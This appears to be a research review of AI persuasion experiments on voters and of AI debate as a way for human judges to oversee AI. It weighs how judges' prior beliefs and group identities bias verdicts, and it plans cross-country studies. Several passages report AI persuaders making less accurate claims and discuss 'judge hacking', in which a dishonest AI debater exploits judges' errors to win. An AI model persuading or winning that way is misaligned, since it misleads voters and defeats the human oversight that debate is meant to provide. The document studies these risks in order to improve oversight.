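Flores and colleagues surveyed 12,955 people, but for a question about party systems their sample is seven countries. Interviewing more people in each country would make each country's result more precise but would not enlarge that sample. To reach statistical significance, a correlation between a national characteristic and the size of the bias has to be at least 0.75 with seven countries, 0.58 with 12, and 0.40 with 25. A study of seven countries could easily miss a moderately important cause.

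Causes that occur together are even harder to tell apart. Countries with majoritarian elections tend to have fewer large parties and more hostility between them, and many of them are English-speaking and share news and political ideas with the United States. Suppose that, across countries, having fewer parties has a correlation of 0.8 with hostility. In a model that includes both, the margin of error on each effect grows by a factor of 1/√(1 − 0.8²), or 1.67. Twenty-five countries would then give estimates about as precise as those from nine countries in which the two causes were unrelated. Adding political conflict, wealth and language to the model would widen the margins of error further.

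Testing many explanations on the same few countries also makes a chance finding more likely. Boxell and colleagues tested eight factors. If the factors had nothing to do with hostility and were independent of one another, there would still be about an 8% chance that at least one would produce a p-value of 0.011 or lower. Boxell and colleagues warn that 12 countries with correlated trends don't allow firm conclusions.

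Comparisons within countries are more promising, because they hold the party system constant. A team could choose five issues that differ in how much the parties fight over them, and give people in every country the same kind of table about each. If the bias is larger on the issues the parties fight over more, the number of parties can't be the reason. The researchers could also first measure each person's hostility toward other parties, then randomly label the evidence with the name of a friendly party, a hostile party or no party. Even seven countries would then be useful, since each would be a separate test of the explanations.

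## AI persuasion of voters in the United States, Canada and Poland

A short conversation with an AI system shifted Canadian and Polish voters about three times as far as American voters. Weaker identity-protective cognition outside the United States could explain this gap, but so could several other differences between the experiments, and the evidence favours some of those explanations.

### Three elections, three rounds of messages

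In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Nature, December 2025), Lin, Czarnek and colleagues studied voters before the 2024 American presidential election and the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland. Participants placed themselves on a scale from 0 (strongly for one leading candidate) to 100 (strongly for the other), picked the issue that mattered most to them and explained why in writing. Half of the Americans picked a personal quality, such as integrity, instead of an issue. Participants then exchanged three rounds of messages with an AI model that argued for one of the two candidates, chosen at random, before marking the scale again. The model received their answers and tailored its arguments to them.

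| | United States | Canada | Poland |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candidates | Harris and Trump | Carney and Poilievre | Trzaskowski and Nawrocki |
| Participants | 2,306 | 1,530 | 2,118 |
| Gap between the two groups afterwards, in points | 2.9 (2.0 to 3.7) | 10.0 (7.5 to 12.6) | 9.9 (6.7 to 13.2) |
| Gap when the AI avoided facts | Not tested | 4.2 | 2.2 |

The gap is between people who talked to one candidate's AI and people who talked to the other's, so it adds two shifts in opposite directions. In Canada and Poland, each AI moved people about 5 points towards its candidate. The main figures for those countries come from the 766 Canadians and 523 Poles who talked to the standard version of the AI, while the other participants talked to versions with different instructions.

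In all three countries, the AI moved its candidate's opponents more than supporters, according to Nature Asia's press release *Artificial intelligence* (2025). The effect on voting plans was larger in Canada and Poland than in the United States. The peer-review file, *Persuading Voters using Human-AI Dialogues*, reports that in Canada and Poland each candidate's share rose by about 10 percentage points among people who had not planned to vote for that candidate. In the United States, the pro-Harris AI raised Harris's share by 2.1 points and the pro-Trump AI raised Trump's by 1.4, with no detectable difference between supporters and opponents.

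Part of the contrast between opponents and supporters comes from the scale. Most supporters started at or very near their candidate's end, so they had little room to move closer. If their second answer differed slightly by chance, they could only appear to move away. This may be why Nawrocki's own supporters moved 3.3 points towards his rival after talking to a pro-Nawrocki AI that avoided facts.

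Lin and colleagues measured how long the effect lasted only in the United States, where 84% of participants answered again after an average of 41 days. About a third of each person's immediate change remained. But the gap between people who had talked to one AI and people who had talked to the other had shrunk to 0.75 points, about a quarter of its original size, and was not statistically distinguishable from zero.

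### Facts, some of them wrong

The models relied mostly on politeness and factual claims, as Lin and colleagues had instructed. In Poland, the researchers also tested an AI with no instructions about how to persuade, and it behaved in much the same way and was about as persuasive. Telling the AI not to tailor its arguments made no detectable difference, but telling it to avoid facts removed more than half of the effect in Canada and more than three-quarters in Poland.

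That last instruction forbade critical thinking and counterevidence as well as facts, and one referee called it "extremely lobotomizing". In one example, the AI compared the economy to a garden and Carney to a skilled gardener. The experiment therefore shows that specific arguments persuade better than vague metaphors, but it doesn't isolate how much of the difference comes from the facts.

The researchers had another AI model, from Perplexity, score the accuracy of the messages from 0 to 100. In the United States, the pro-Trump AI scored 22.5 points lower than the pro-Harris AI. The AI for the right-wing candidate also scored lower in Canada, by about 2 points, and in Poland, by about 6. The researchers then had twelve other models write opening replies to participants, and these models also scored lower when arguing for Trump than for Harris.

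A low score does not always mean a statement is false. The checker gave 0 to a passage praising Harris's transparency and to one praising Trump's integrity, partly for bias. Still, its ratings of 207 news articles agreed well with those of professional fact-checkers, and a panel of 801 Democrats and Republicans agreed, on average, with its verdict on each of the 80 AI statements they reviewed.

Lin and colleagues found no link between how accurate the AI was and how much it persuaded. Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* describes AIs as "equally persuasive when they're telling the truth or lying". That claim is stronger than the experiment supports, because the researchers did not randomly assign participants to hear true or false claims, and the less accurate conversations also differed in other ways, such as which candidate the AI supported.

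### Why Americans moved less

The Canadian gap exceeds the American one by 7.2 points, with a margin of error of about 2.7, so the difference is too large to be chance. Some of the difference comes from the American conversations about personal qualities, which persuaded people less. In the American conversations about policy alone, the gap was about 3.8 points, still about 6 points smaller than the Canadian one.

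A referee asked whether political polarization or the number of parties might explain the difference between the countries. The researchers added three possible explanations to the paper but tested none of them: Americans already knew a great deal about Trump, the United States has two main parties, and the American AI may have sent mixed messages because it was supposed to win opponents over while also discouraging them from voting. They had chosen Canada and Poland because both had important elections coming up and the team included people who knew the two countries, not because of a particular difference between the countries.

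The best evidence about familiarity comes from the United States. Lin and colleagues also had an AI argue for or against legalizing psychedelic drugs with 350 people in Massachusetts, shortly before the state voted on the question. Among people without a strong opinion, the gap between those who heard arguments for legalization and those who heard arguments against it was 22.7 points. Even strong opponents of legalization moved 14.8 points towards it, compared with similar people who had talked to an AI about cats and dogs. So Americans are not generally harder to persuade than Canadians or Poles. However, psychedelics are both less familiar than Trump and less tied to party, so this experiment cannot show whether people were easier to persuade because they knew less about the subject or because they had no identity to protect.

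Differences between the AI models explain little. The American experiment used OpenAI's GPT-4o, and the Canadian and Polish experiments used a GPT model alongside others. With GPT alone, the gap was still 11.0 points in Canada and 7.6 in Poland.

People who trusted AI more were persuaded more, but average trust was lower in Canada (42 out of 100) than in the United States (54), so this difference would have made the Canadian effect smaller. The effect of timing is harder to assess because no one repeated the experiment at different points in the same campaign. The American conversations took place about two months before the vote. The Massachusetts experiment found large effects in the last week before the vote, so an approaching election doesn't by itself stop people from changing their minds.

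The number of parties may matter in Poland, where many participants preferred a candidate outside the experiment. After talking to the AI that argued for the right-wing candidate, about 90% of Americans and 81% of Canadians said they would vote for one of the two candidates in the experiment, but only about 50% of Poles said so about the first round of their election. The researchers still classified every Polish participant as a supporter of Trzaskowski or Nawrocki, according to which side of the scale they were on, so many of these "supporters" had little reason to defend either man. This would make Poles easier to persuade even if committed Polish partisans were as protective as American ones. It explains Canada less well, because most Canadians supported one of the two candidates.

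The conversations made Canadians feel warmer towards the party the AI argued for, by 2.2 points for the Liberals and 3.9 for the Conservatives, and had a similar effect on how Poles felt about each candidate's voters. They did not detectably change Americans' feelings towards either party. This difference does look like weaker identity protection abroad, but the American experiment could easily have missed an effect of the same relative size. In Canada, the change in warmth was about a fifth to two-fifths of the change in candidate preference, and the same proportion in the United States would be only 0.6 to 1.1 points.

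A fairer test would compare people within each country. If identity protection limits persuasion, people strongly attached to a party should move less than people who only lean towards it, even when both know the candidates equally well. Lin and colleagues found that politically involved people moved less in all the countries, but they are probably both better informed and more attached to their side.

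### Moving and still being biased

Lin and colleagues argue that their results are "starkly inconsistent" with theories of politically motivated reasoning, because facts changed the minds of people who had a reason to reject them. The finding counts against a strong version of the theory, in which partisans ignore unwelcome evidence altogether, and is encouraging for anyone who plans to use partisans as judges.

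But people can give unwelcome evidence too little weight and still change their views a lot. Suppose, for simplicity, that the scale measured how likely people think Carney is to be the better prime minister. A supporter starts at 95% and gives the AI's arguments a likelihood ratio of 2, while an opponent starts at 20% and gives them only 1.3. By Bayes' theorem, the supporter rises to 97.4% and the opponent to 24.5%. The opponent moves almost twice as many points despite discounting the arguments.

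These experiments can't detect biased evaluation because the AI wrote different arguments for each person, and supporters were too close to the end of the scale for their movement to reliably show how they judged the evidence.

### British opinions on 707 issues

A much larger British study supports the view that people's opinions can shift substantially. Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) tested 19 AI models in more than 91,000 conversations about 707 political issues. Vargiu and Nai (2025), two of the Lin paper's referees, report in their commentary *AI chatbots can persuade voters* that larger models were more persuasive, but that additional training for persuasion mattered more, making models up to 50% more effective.

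Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that an AI with everything set to maximize persuasion could move opinion by 16 points on average, and by 26 points among people who had disagreed with its position. As in the election experiments, the effect was larger among people who had disagreed, which may again be partly because they had more room to move. The 26-point estimate also concerns people who disagreed on an issue, not supporters of an opposing party, so it provides little evidence about whether party identity makes Britons resist persuasion.

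The British figures don't show that Britons are easier to persuade than Americans, because the issues were different and the largest effects came from an AI that the researchers had optimized for persuasion. Optimizing it this way also made it less accurate. AI debate systems trained only to win may have the same problem.

### Persuading a voter and informing a judge

These experiments measure how one AI, arguing unopposed, affects voters' preferences, which have no correct answer. Judges in AI debate instead hear two sides and have to choose the right answer, and an AI can persuade them without making them more accurate.

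Suppose a judge starts at 50% on a question with two possible answers, and a single AI argues for one of them. If the judge moves to 60% for that answer whether it is right or wrong, the AI has persuaded the judge without improving the judge's accuracy. Over many questions, with the AI on the right side half the time, the judge still gives the truth an average of 50%. If the judge moves to 60% when the AI is right but only 52% when it is wrong, the average rises to 54%. The gain in accuracy depends on the difference between those two shifts, which an experiment on voting cannot measure. The closest comparison is consultancy, in which one AI argues for an assigned answer that may be wrong, and researchers can check the judge's verdict against the correct answer.

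An opposing AI would also change the size of the effect. In Canada, the pro-Carney AI moved people 4.6 points toward him, and the pro-Poilievre AI moved them 5.2 points the other way. If the effects added up, hearing both would leave the average voter about half a point from where they started. Large effects from one-sided persuasion therefore don't imply that a debate would overcome judges' prior beliefs, which may decide the verdict when the two sides are equally persuasive.

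Participants may also have been less guarded than judges would be. According to Nature Asia, they knew the AI would try to persuade them. But Lin and colleagues write that in the American experiment, the instructions called the AI neutral and non-judgemental, and participants learned its real purpose only afterwards. A judge who knows that each debater is arguing for an assigned answer has good reason to be sceptical of both, and may find it easier to dismiss the one whose answer is unwelcome.

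## Judges' prior beliefs in AI debate experiments

Unlike the election experiments, experiments on AI debate can show whether the arguments made judges more accurate. Two of these experiments also grouped judges by their prior beliefs, and in both, debate seemed to help judges on either side. Neither grouped judges by political identity or compared countries, so it is unclear whether identity-protective cognition distorts their verdicts.

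### Judges without opinions

Earlier experiments deliberately avoided prior beliefs. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, asked people about science-fiction stories they hadn't read. Two debaters who had read the story argued for opposing answers and could show the judge short, verified quotations. The judges had almost no other information, and in 91% of the debates they began by giving each answer a probability between 45% and 55%. With human debaters, judges chose the right answer 84% of the time after a debate and 74% after consultancy. When GPT-4 argued instead, accuracy was 78% with debate and 80% with consultancy, partly because GPT-4 was bad at defending wrong answers.

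In Michael and colleagues' experiment, the same 19 people served as debaters and judges. All worked for New York University: 12 undergraduates from its debate team, six members of the research team and one master's student. The main text doesn't mention their nationality or politics. The researchers warn that they didn't test judges with strong existing views, and that debate might work differently on political or ideologically charged questions.

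*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) used the same kind of stories with AI debaters. Judges reached 88% accuracy with debate, 78% with consultancy and 60% with no arguments. The researchers recruited 30 people through Pareto, a platform that finds annotators by referral, and kept 21 after a test phase. The researchers also don't report the judges' nationality or politics in the main text.

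Khan and colleagues chose their 21 judges partly by how often they agreed with the other judges. This is a sensible way to find careful readers when the questions are about a story, but on a political question it could exclude people just for being in the minority.

### Mainstream and sceptical judges on COVID-19

For *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) looked for judges who already had strong beliefs. They surveyed 650 people in the United States through Prolific and selected 68. Half of these held mainstream scientific views about COVID-19. The other half were sceptics, who believed that the virus was man-made and that vaccines and masks didn't work.

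The judges decided whether claims about the disease were true or false, such as the claim that homemade cloth masks block viruses less well than surgical masks. In a debate, two copies of GPT-4o argued for three rounds, and the judge could question them after each round. In consultancy, one copy argued for an answer chosen at random. The table shows the percentage of correct answers before and after debate or consultancy.

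| | Before debate | After debate | Before consultancy | After consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All judges | 63.2 | 70.1 | 61.4 | 60.0 |
| Mainstream | 64.2 | 71.1 | 63.4 | 55.9 |
| Sceptical | 62.0 | 69.0 | 59.3 | 64.3 |

The paper's abstract gives the improvement from debate as 15.2% for mainstream judges and 4.7% for sceptics. These figures are the percentage-point differences in accuracy between debate and consultancy, not the gains from before the debate to after it. Mainstream judges were right 71.1% of the time after debate and 55.9% after consultancy, while sceptics were right 69.0% of the time after debate and 64.3% after consultancy. From before the debate to after it, the two groups gained almost the same amount, 6.9 points for mainstream judges and 7.0 points for sceptics.

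Rahman and colleagues' results don't show that debate's advantage over consultancy differed between mainstream judges and sceptics, although it was statistically significant only for mainstream judges (p = 0.2 for sceptics). The difference between the two advantages was 10.5 points, with a margin of error of about 12 points if every session counts as independent. The researchers also tested the difference with a model that allows for the same person judging several claims. In that model, the odds ratio for being right in debate versus consultancy was 1.55 times as large for mainstream judges as for sceptics, with a margin of error from 0.87 to 2.74 (p = 0.13). They write in one heading that debate "equalizes performance across belief groups", which is a stronger claim than this result can support.

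The contrast between 15.2 and 4.7 comes mostly from consultancy. When judges started with the right answer and the consultant argued against it, mainstream judges abandoned it in 61% of sessions and sceptics in 39%. When judges started with the wrong answer and the consultant argued for the right one, both groups usually changed their minds (78% and 72%). General wariness of a lone adviser may not explain why sceptics resisted bad advice more often, since it should also have made them slower to accept good advice. Each percentage comes from only 40 to 76 sessions, so the pattern needs to be replicated before anyone builds a theory on it.

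The comparison between consultancy and debate has another weakness. All 68 judges did consultancy first, and the researchers then picked 51 of them for the debates, favouring those who had engaged thoughtfully and explained their reasoning well. The debate judges were therefore more practised and probably more careful. They didn't start with much more knowledge, since accuracy before the arguments was about the same in both phases, but they may have been better at weighing arguments, which could explain some of debate's 10-point overall advantage.

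Judges who started with a wrong answer were less likely to switch to the right one after a debate if they were more confident. 62% of those with low confidence switched, compared with 50% of those with moderate confidence and 33% of those with high confidence. This isn't a sign of motivated reasoning, because an unbiased person would also need more evidence to give up a firmer belief. But it does mean that debate may work less well on questions people have argued about for years than on unfamiliar ones.

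### Debates about little-known science

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) chose ten scientific and technological topics on which most people have only weak beliefs, such as nuclear fusion, quantum computers and images of black holes. For each topic they wrote one true and one false general statement, followed by ten more specific questions.

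For one topic, judges first said whether they thought humans had developed aircraft that could fly faster than sound. They then chose between two accounts of American policy in the 1970s: that the government banned supersonic passenger flights, or that it funded research and gave up because such flights weren't viable. Someone who thinks supersonic aircraft never existed would tend to choose the second account, which is false. Across the human experiments, people's general beliefs matched their specific answers 67% of the time.

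The researchers recruited about 690 people on Prolific for five experiments, including some in which judges deliberated in groups, and kept the answers of 507. In the main result for single judges, 92 people each read one debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% (p = 0.028). Among 80 people who talked to a consultant instead, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, a change that could easily be due to chance.

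The final accuracy of 57.6% (53 right answers out of 92) is not clearly better than chance. The debate group had also started below 50%, so some improvement would have been likely even if people had ignored the arguments and guessed again. But people who started with the wrong answer switched more often (19 of 54, or 35%) than people who started with the right one (4 of 38, or 11%). Random guessing would have made both groups switch equally often, so the debates apparently helped people tell which answer to keep.

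Consultancy made people switch answers more often than debate did, but without the same selectivity. About 41% of those who started wrong switched, and so did 44% of those who started right. Their average confidence still rose from 57 to 73 out of 100, more than it did after debate (58 to 68).

| | Before debate | After debate | Before consultancy | After consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General belief correct | 61.7 | 70.2 | 60.4 | 58.3 |
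| General belief mistaken | 20.0 | 44.4 | 37.5 | 34.4 |

Judges with a mistaken general belief gained more from debate than the other group, although they had more room to improve and neither group's change was significant on its own. After debate, they were still wrong more often than right. The gap between the two groups shrank from 42 points to 26, whereas Rahman and colleagues' mainstream and sceptical judges ended only 2 points apart.

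That contrast probably has more to do with the questions than with the judges. Carro and colleagues wrote their questions so that a mistaken general belief would always lead to the wrong specific answer. A sceptic's general view of COVID-19 can lead to either the right or the wrong answer. For example, the claim about cloth masks is true, and someone who distrusts masks may accept it more easily than someone who believes in them.

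In another version of the experiment, 89 judges read a debate on one question and then answered a different question on the same topic. Their accuracy was 58.4% (margin of error 49% to 67%). The researchers suggest that the benefit of debate carries over to related questions. It may, but this result is also compatible with no benefit.

### Why sorting by belief doesn't test identity protection

None of the four experiments compared judges by country or party.

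| | Judges | Nationality | Politics | Questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues | 19 university employees | Not given in the main text | Not given in the main text | Science-fiction stories |
| Khan and colleagues | 21 paid annotators | Not given in the main text | Not given in the main text | Science-fiction stories |
| Rahman and colleagues | 68 people, 51 of them in the debates | All living in the United States | Recorded, but not used to sort judges | COVID-19 |
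| Carro and colleagues | 92 for debate, 80 for consultancy | Not reported; first language English | Not reported | Little-known science |

To test for identity-protective cognition, researchers need to know which group a judge belongs to and which answer would suit that group. The two experiments that sorted judges did so by belief instead. People with different beliefs will often reach different verdicts on the same debate without any bias, as Rita and Daphne did when they read the same climate study.

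Americans had divided by party over COVID-19, but a judge's belief is only a rough guide to which group they belong to. Rahman and colleagues' experiment counted a sceptical Republican and a sceptical Democrat as the same kind of judge, although perhaps only one of them would lose standing among friends by accepting that a vaccine works. The researchers recorded whether each judge was conservative, liberal or moderate, but used the answers only as a control in their analysis of consultancy. The main analysis of debate instead included whether judges lived in a city, a suburb or the countryside.

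They also didn't classify the claims by which side the right answer would suit, so the averages could hide biased evaluation. Suppose judges are right 80% of the time when the correct answer suits their side and 60% of the time when it doesn't. If half of the correct answers suit each side, both groups will average 70%. That is close to the 71.1% and 69.0% that mainstream and sceptical judges achieved. Their similar accuracy is therefore no evidence that they judged without bias. Some claims, such as one that men often develop more antibodies than women, may not have suited either side.

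A reanalysis could get closer to an answer by labelling each claim as fitting the views of sceptics, mainstream judges or neither, then checking whether each group did better on claims that fit its own views. With 51 debate judges, it would detect only a large bias, and it would still cover only one country.

Carro and colleagues recruited native English speakers on Prolific, selecting by language rather than residence, so their judges may have come from several countries, such as the United States, Britain, Ireland, Canada and Australia. The paper and its appendices don't report how many judges came from each country, so readers can't compare them by country. The language requirement would have kept out most people from multiparty countries such as Sweden, Denmark and the Netherlands.

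The bigger obstacle is the choice of topics. Few people would lose a friend over whether a supercomputer can perform a billion billion calculations per second. Lab-grown models of embryos could matter to some religious groups, but they were only one of the ten topics. If judges from five countries had all weighed these debates fairly, the most likely reason would be that the topics didn't threaten their group identities.

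Carro and colleagues chose such topics because they think politically polarized questions often have no objective answer to check verdicts against. Many political questions, such as whether taxes should be lower, do lack one. But researchers can find exceptions, as Rahman and colleagues did with fact-checked claims about a virus, or make up the evidence, as Kahan did with the gun-ban table.

Political topics would also change what counts as evidence in a debate. In the experiments with stories, software confirmed that each quotation came from the text, and 81% of the judges who answered a survey by Khan and colleagues said they relied mostly on quotations. No single text can settle a dispute about vaccines, so Rahman and colleagues let debaters cite both reliable sources and sources of misinformation, none of which the judges could open. A judge then has to decide whom to trust, and in some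 countries trust in scientists varies with people's politics.

### A newer study and simulated judges

*AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) describes a preregistered plan for an experiment in which 400 people each judge one debate. Its hypotheses are that judges favour a debater who exploits anchoring (the pull of the first figure or idea a person encounters), uses jargon, includes a fallacy or writes more. These tactics can work on people whatever their politics, so the hypotheses don't concern identity protection.

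*AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025) used AI to simulate the opinions of judges with invented personas. These opinions tended to conflict with the AI debater's beliefs. The questions were subjective, so the experiment couldn't measure whether the judges became more accurate.

Rahman and colleagues compared human judges with simulated ones by giving GPT-4o a persona based on each person's age, politics, religion and COVID-19 beliefs, then having it judge the same claims. In debates, GPT-4o agreed with the person it was imitating 66% of the time, compared with 68% when it had no persona. In consultancy, the personas raised agreement from 52% to 65%.

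Carro and colleagues told AI judges which general belief to hold, and some of them responded to debate quite differently from people. Among judges who started with a mistaken belief, Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 13% to 8%, while people's accuracy rose from 20% to 44%. Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy rose only from 4% to 20%. These results give little reason to expect that an AI playing a Swede or a Pole would judge a debate as Swedes or Poles do.

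## Choosing and analysing an international pool of debate judges

In the experiments outside the United States, bias ranged from about 19 points among Swedes reading about refugees to almost nothing among Britons reading about carbon emissions. Anyone recruiting debate judges from several countries should therefore expect the bias to vary and plan an analysis that can detect the variation.

### What a pooled average hides

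Suppose researchers recruit equal numbers of judges from five countries. In one country, judges are right 10 percentage points more often when the correct answer is congenial than when it is uncongenial. In the other four, there is no gap. The pooled gap is (10 + 0 + 0 + 0 + 0) / 5 = 2 points.

With 500 judgments per country and accuracy near 60%, the margin of error on the pooled gap is about 4 points, so the researchers would report no significant bias. In the biased country alone, the margin is about 9 points, so a 10-point gap there would be significant. A developer who saw only the pooled result would keep training AI systems on that country's verdicts, rewarding answers that suit its judges.

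If the researchers test five countries separately at the usual 5% level, they have a 23% chance of at least one false positive (1 − 0.95⁵) even if no country has any bias. They should first test whether the gaps differ between countries, and then report every country's gap with its margin of error.

Gaps can also cancel out when researchers average across countries. In the Queensland survey, Americans on the right were more sceptical than those on the left about human-caused climate change, while Indians on the right were less sceptical than those on the left. If researchers label evidence of human causes as uncongenial to the right everywhere, a 10-point bias in each country will appear as +10 in the United States and −10 in India, which averages to zero. They need to label each claim by what the judge's group believes in the judge's country.

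### Panels of three

A developer may care more about the verdict of a panel than about individual judges. If three judges make independent errors and each is right with probability p, the majority is right with probability

3p² − 2p³

A panel of three is therefore right 42.5% of the time if each judge is right 45% of the time, 64.8% if each is right 60% of the time, and 84.4% if each is right 75% of the time. Voting makes the panel more accurate than its individual judges if they are usually right, and less accurate if they are usually wrong.

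Judges who never speak to each other can still make the same mistakes. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021), common causes such as shared evidence or a shared way of thinking usually make voters' errors correlated. A shared group identity could do the same. The table uses hypothetical numbers to show what happens when members of group A vote in panels, and when a judge from elsewhere replaces one of them. It assumes that members of group A are right 75% of the time when the correct answer is congenial and 45% when it is uncongenial.

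| Panel | Right answer suits group A | Right answer doesn't suit group A | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| One judge from group A | 75.0% | 45.0% | 60.0% |
| Three from group A | 84.4% | 42.5% | 63.5% |
| Two from group A, one unbiased judge (right 60% of the time) | 78.8% | 50.0% | 64.4% |
| Two from group A, one with the opposite bias | 73.1% | 57.4% | 65.3% |

Voting within group A widens the gap from 30 points to 42. A very large panel from group A would almost always be right when the answer was congenial and almost always wrong when it wasn't, so its accuracy would average 50%, worse than a single judge's. Adding one judge with the opposite bias narrows the gap to 16 points but improves the average only slightly.

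Mixing judges from different countries helps only if they make different errors. An American and a Swede who both oppose immigration may misjudge a debate about border policy in the same way, while two Americans from opposing parties may make different errors. Mixing political sides within a country may therefore limit identity bias more than mixing nationalities does.

Adding judges can also lower a panel's accuracy. If a judge who is right 75% of the time votes with two who are each right 55% of the time, perhaps because they are reading in a second language, the majority is right only 67% of the time.

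Carro and colleagues describe a 2026 paper by Voudouris, Witte and Akata on "judge hacking", in which an AI debater exploits the errors that judges tend to make. Voudouris, Witte and Akata argue on theoretical grounds that such errors could let a dishonest debater win, and that diverse juries might reduce the danger. The table supports the case for diverse juries when biases differ between groups, but a trick that fools nearly everyone would also fool a diverse jury.

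### Votes and discussion in practice

Carro and colleagues estimated how panels would have done by grouping 216 people from three of their experiments, after the experiments were over, into 72 panels of three who had read the same debate. The majority was right in 43.1% of the panels before the debate and 62.5% after it. When the researchers gave more weight to confident judges, the figures were 45.8% and 65.3%. Both increases were statistically significant (p = 0.028).

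Most of the improvement came from the debate, not the voting. After the debate, 58.6% of the 324 people in the three experiments were right. The formula above predicts that panels of three independent judges with that accuracy would be right 62.8% of the time, almost exactly the 62.5% the researchers found. Voting therefore added about 4 points. Weighting votes by confidence added two more correct groups out of 72, which could easily be chance.

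Voting also seems to have widened the gap between judges with different prior beliefs. After the debate, about 70% of individuals with a correct general belief about the topic answered correctly, compared with 44% of those with a mistaken one. Among panels, 83% of those where most members had a correct belief answered correctly, compared with 42% of those where most had a mistaken one. A shared political bias should have the same effect, although these panels differed in belief rather than identity.

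Discussion didn't make people more accurate. Carro and colleagues had 127 people discuss the debate in small online groups for 3 to 10 minutes. Accuracy was 63.0% before the discussion and 62.2% after it, while average confidence rose from 66 to 71 out of 100. Another 105 people each talked to two AI models that argued for opposite answers, and their accuracy rose from 54.3% to 57.1%, an increase that could be due to chance.

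*Cognitive Science*, a research agenda from the UK's AI Security Institute, cites earlier work in which discussion greatly improved a group's accuracy, so its researchers had reason to expect more. One possible explanation for the shortfall is that discussion helps when people know different things, and these judges had all just read the same debate. Judges from several countries might have more to tell each other.

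An experiment by Carro and colleagues with panels of seven AI judges offers some support for this idea. When all seven were copies of one model, their accuracy was 50.9% before discussion and 48.1% after, a difference that could be due to chance. When the panel mixed several models with different personas, accuracy rose from 58.3% to 64.3% (p = 0.006). The mixed panels varied both the models and the personas, so it is unclear which helped, and people may not respond to disagreement as AI models do. It is safest to record each judge's verdict before any discussion, so that researchers can also analyse the independent votes.

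Weighting votes by confidence is riskier in an international pool. In the human experiments, judges with a confidence of at least 75 were right 74% of the time, compared with 61% for all judges, so confidence does help predict accuracy. But if Americans tend to report 80 when equally certain Swedes report 65, the weighting will favour Americans for no good reason. UK AISI raises the possibility of giving less weight to people whose confidence is a poor guide to their accuracy. Researchers could identify these people with practice questions.

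### How many judgments a comparison needs

To compare bias in two countries, researchers need four cells: congenial and uncongenial claims in country A, and the same in country B. The quantity of interest is

(A congenial − A uncongenial) − (B congenial − B uncongenial)

If accuracy is near 60% and each cell contains n independent judgments, the variance of each cell's accuracy is 0.6 × 0.4 / n. The variances of the four cells add up, so the standard error of the whole expression is √(4 × 0.24 / n). For an 80% chance of a significant result at the 5% level, the true difference has to be 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.80 standard errors. For a difference of 10 points, this gives

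n = 2.80² × 4 × 0.24 / 0.10² ≈ 750

The study therefore needs about 3,000 judgments in total to detect a 10-point difference in bias between countries, four times as many as it takes to detect a 10-point gap within one country. Even that may be too few, because a 10-point difference would be larger than the entire bias Stagnaro and colleagues measured in the United States, which was 9.3 points. Detecting a 5-point difference would take about 12,000 judgments.

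Experiments on AI debate have been much smaller because they had a different purpose. Carro and colleagues calculated that they needed at least 200 people, or 20 for each combination of five protocols and two prior beliefs. By the formula above, a study with 20 judgments per cell has an 80% chance of detecting a difference between two gaps only if that difference is at least about 61 points.

Judgments by the same person are not independent, because a careless judge is likely to be careless every time. If all of a person's judgments fall in one cell, researchers should multiply the required number of judgments by 1 + (m − 1)r, where m is the number of judgments per person and r is the correlation between them. With eight judgments per person and a correlation of 0.1, the multiplier is 1.7, so the study needs about 5,100 judgments from 640 people. Giving each person both congenial and uncongenial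 claims largely removes the effect of carelessness, but people will still differ in how biased they are. Rahman and colleagues collected 448 debate judgments from 51 people, who would be a small sample of any country.

More judges can't make up for badly matched claims. If the congenial claims are easier, a gap will appear even without bias. Researchers can avoid this by preparing two versions of each claim with opposite correct answers, as Kahan did with the gun-ban table.

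### Choosing groups and claims in each country

Party may be the right identity to measure in the United States. But in Sweden, whether people were nationally or globally oriented predicted bias about refugees better than party did, and in Britain, people's side in the Brexit referendum may matter more than party on some questions. Researchers should run a pilot survey in each country, asking people which groups matter to them and what most members of those groups believe about each claim. A claim is suitable if the groups disagree about it and their members know that they do.

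The debate question must also have a correct answer. *AI alignment is a human problem*, by Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues, lists biased judgement and contested values as separate problems for people who supervise AI. Asking whether crime rose in the towns that admitted refugees is therefore a better test of biased judgement than asking whether a country should admit more refugees.

A questionnaire used to select judges by how attached they are to a group needs measurement invariance, which means it measures the same thing in the same way in each country. Researchers usually check this in steps. They test whether the questions belong together in every country, then whether each question is as closely related to attachment in one country as in another, and then whether equally attached people from different countries give the same answers on average.

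A fixed cut-off works only if equally attached people get the same score in every country. Suppose researchers invite everyone who scores at least 4 out of 5 for attachment to a party, but people in country B avoid strong answers and score half a point lower than equally attached people in country A. The cut-off then excludes some people in B who are as attached as people it admits in A. The judges from B will be more attached on average, and may show more bias for that reason alone. If the questionnaire doesn't produce comparable scores, researchers can keep people at every level of attachment and test within each country whether more attached people are more biased.

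Strict selection is also expensive. If researchers kept only about one person in ten, as Rahman and colleagues did, they would have to screen about 29,000 people to find 3,000 judges.

The questions about identity should come well before the debate, because the Brexit experiment showed that merely asking them can widen the gap between groups.

Poor language skills can hide a bias or make one appear where there is none. If a third of the judges in a country can't follow the debate and guess at random, a true gap of 10 points shrinks to about 7. If they choose their party's answer instead of guessing, the gap grows. Every judge should therefore read the debate in their own language, and also judge a neutral debate of the same difficulty, for instance about a skin cream. If a country's judges do badly on the neutral debate, the problem is probably the translation or the task. A short quiz on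 each political topic would help separate knowledge from identity, because committed partisans often know more about politics than others.

### Who is missing from an online panel

Carro and colleagues admitted only native English speakers. Admitting anyone who speaks good English would bring in more countries, but Swedes who are happy to judge debates in English are probably younger, better educated and more internationally minded than other Swedes. The study could then miss many of the nationally oriented people who misread the refugee table when it showed that crime had fallen.

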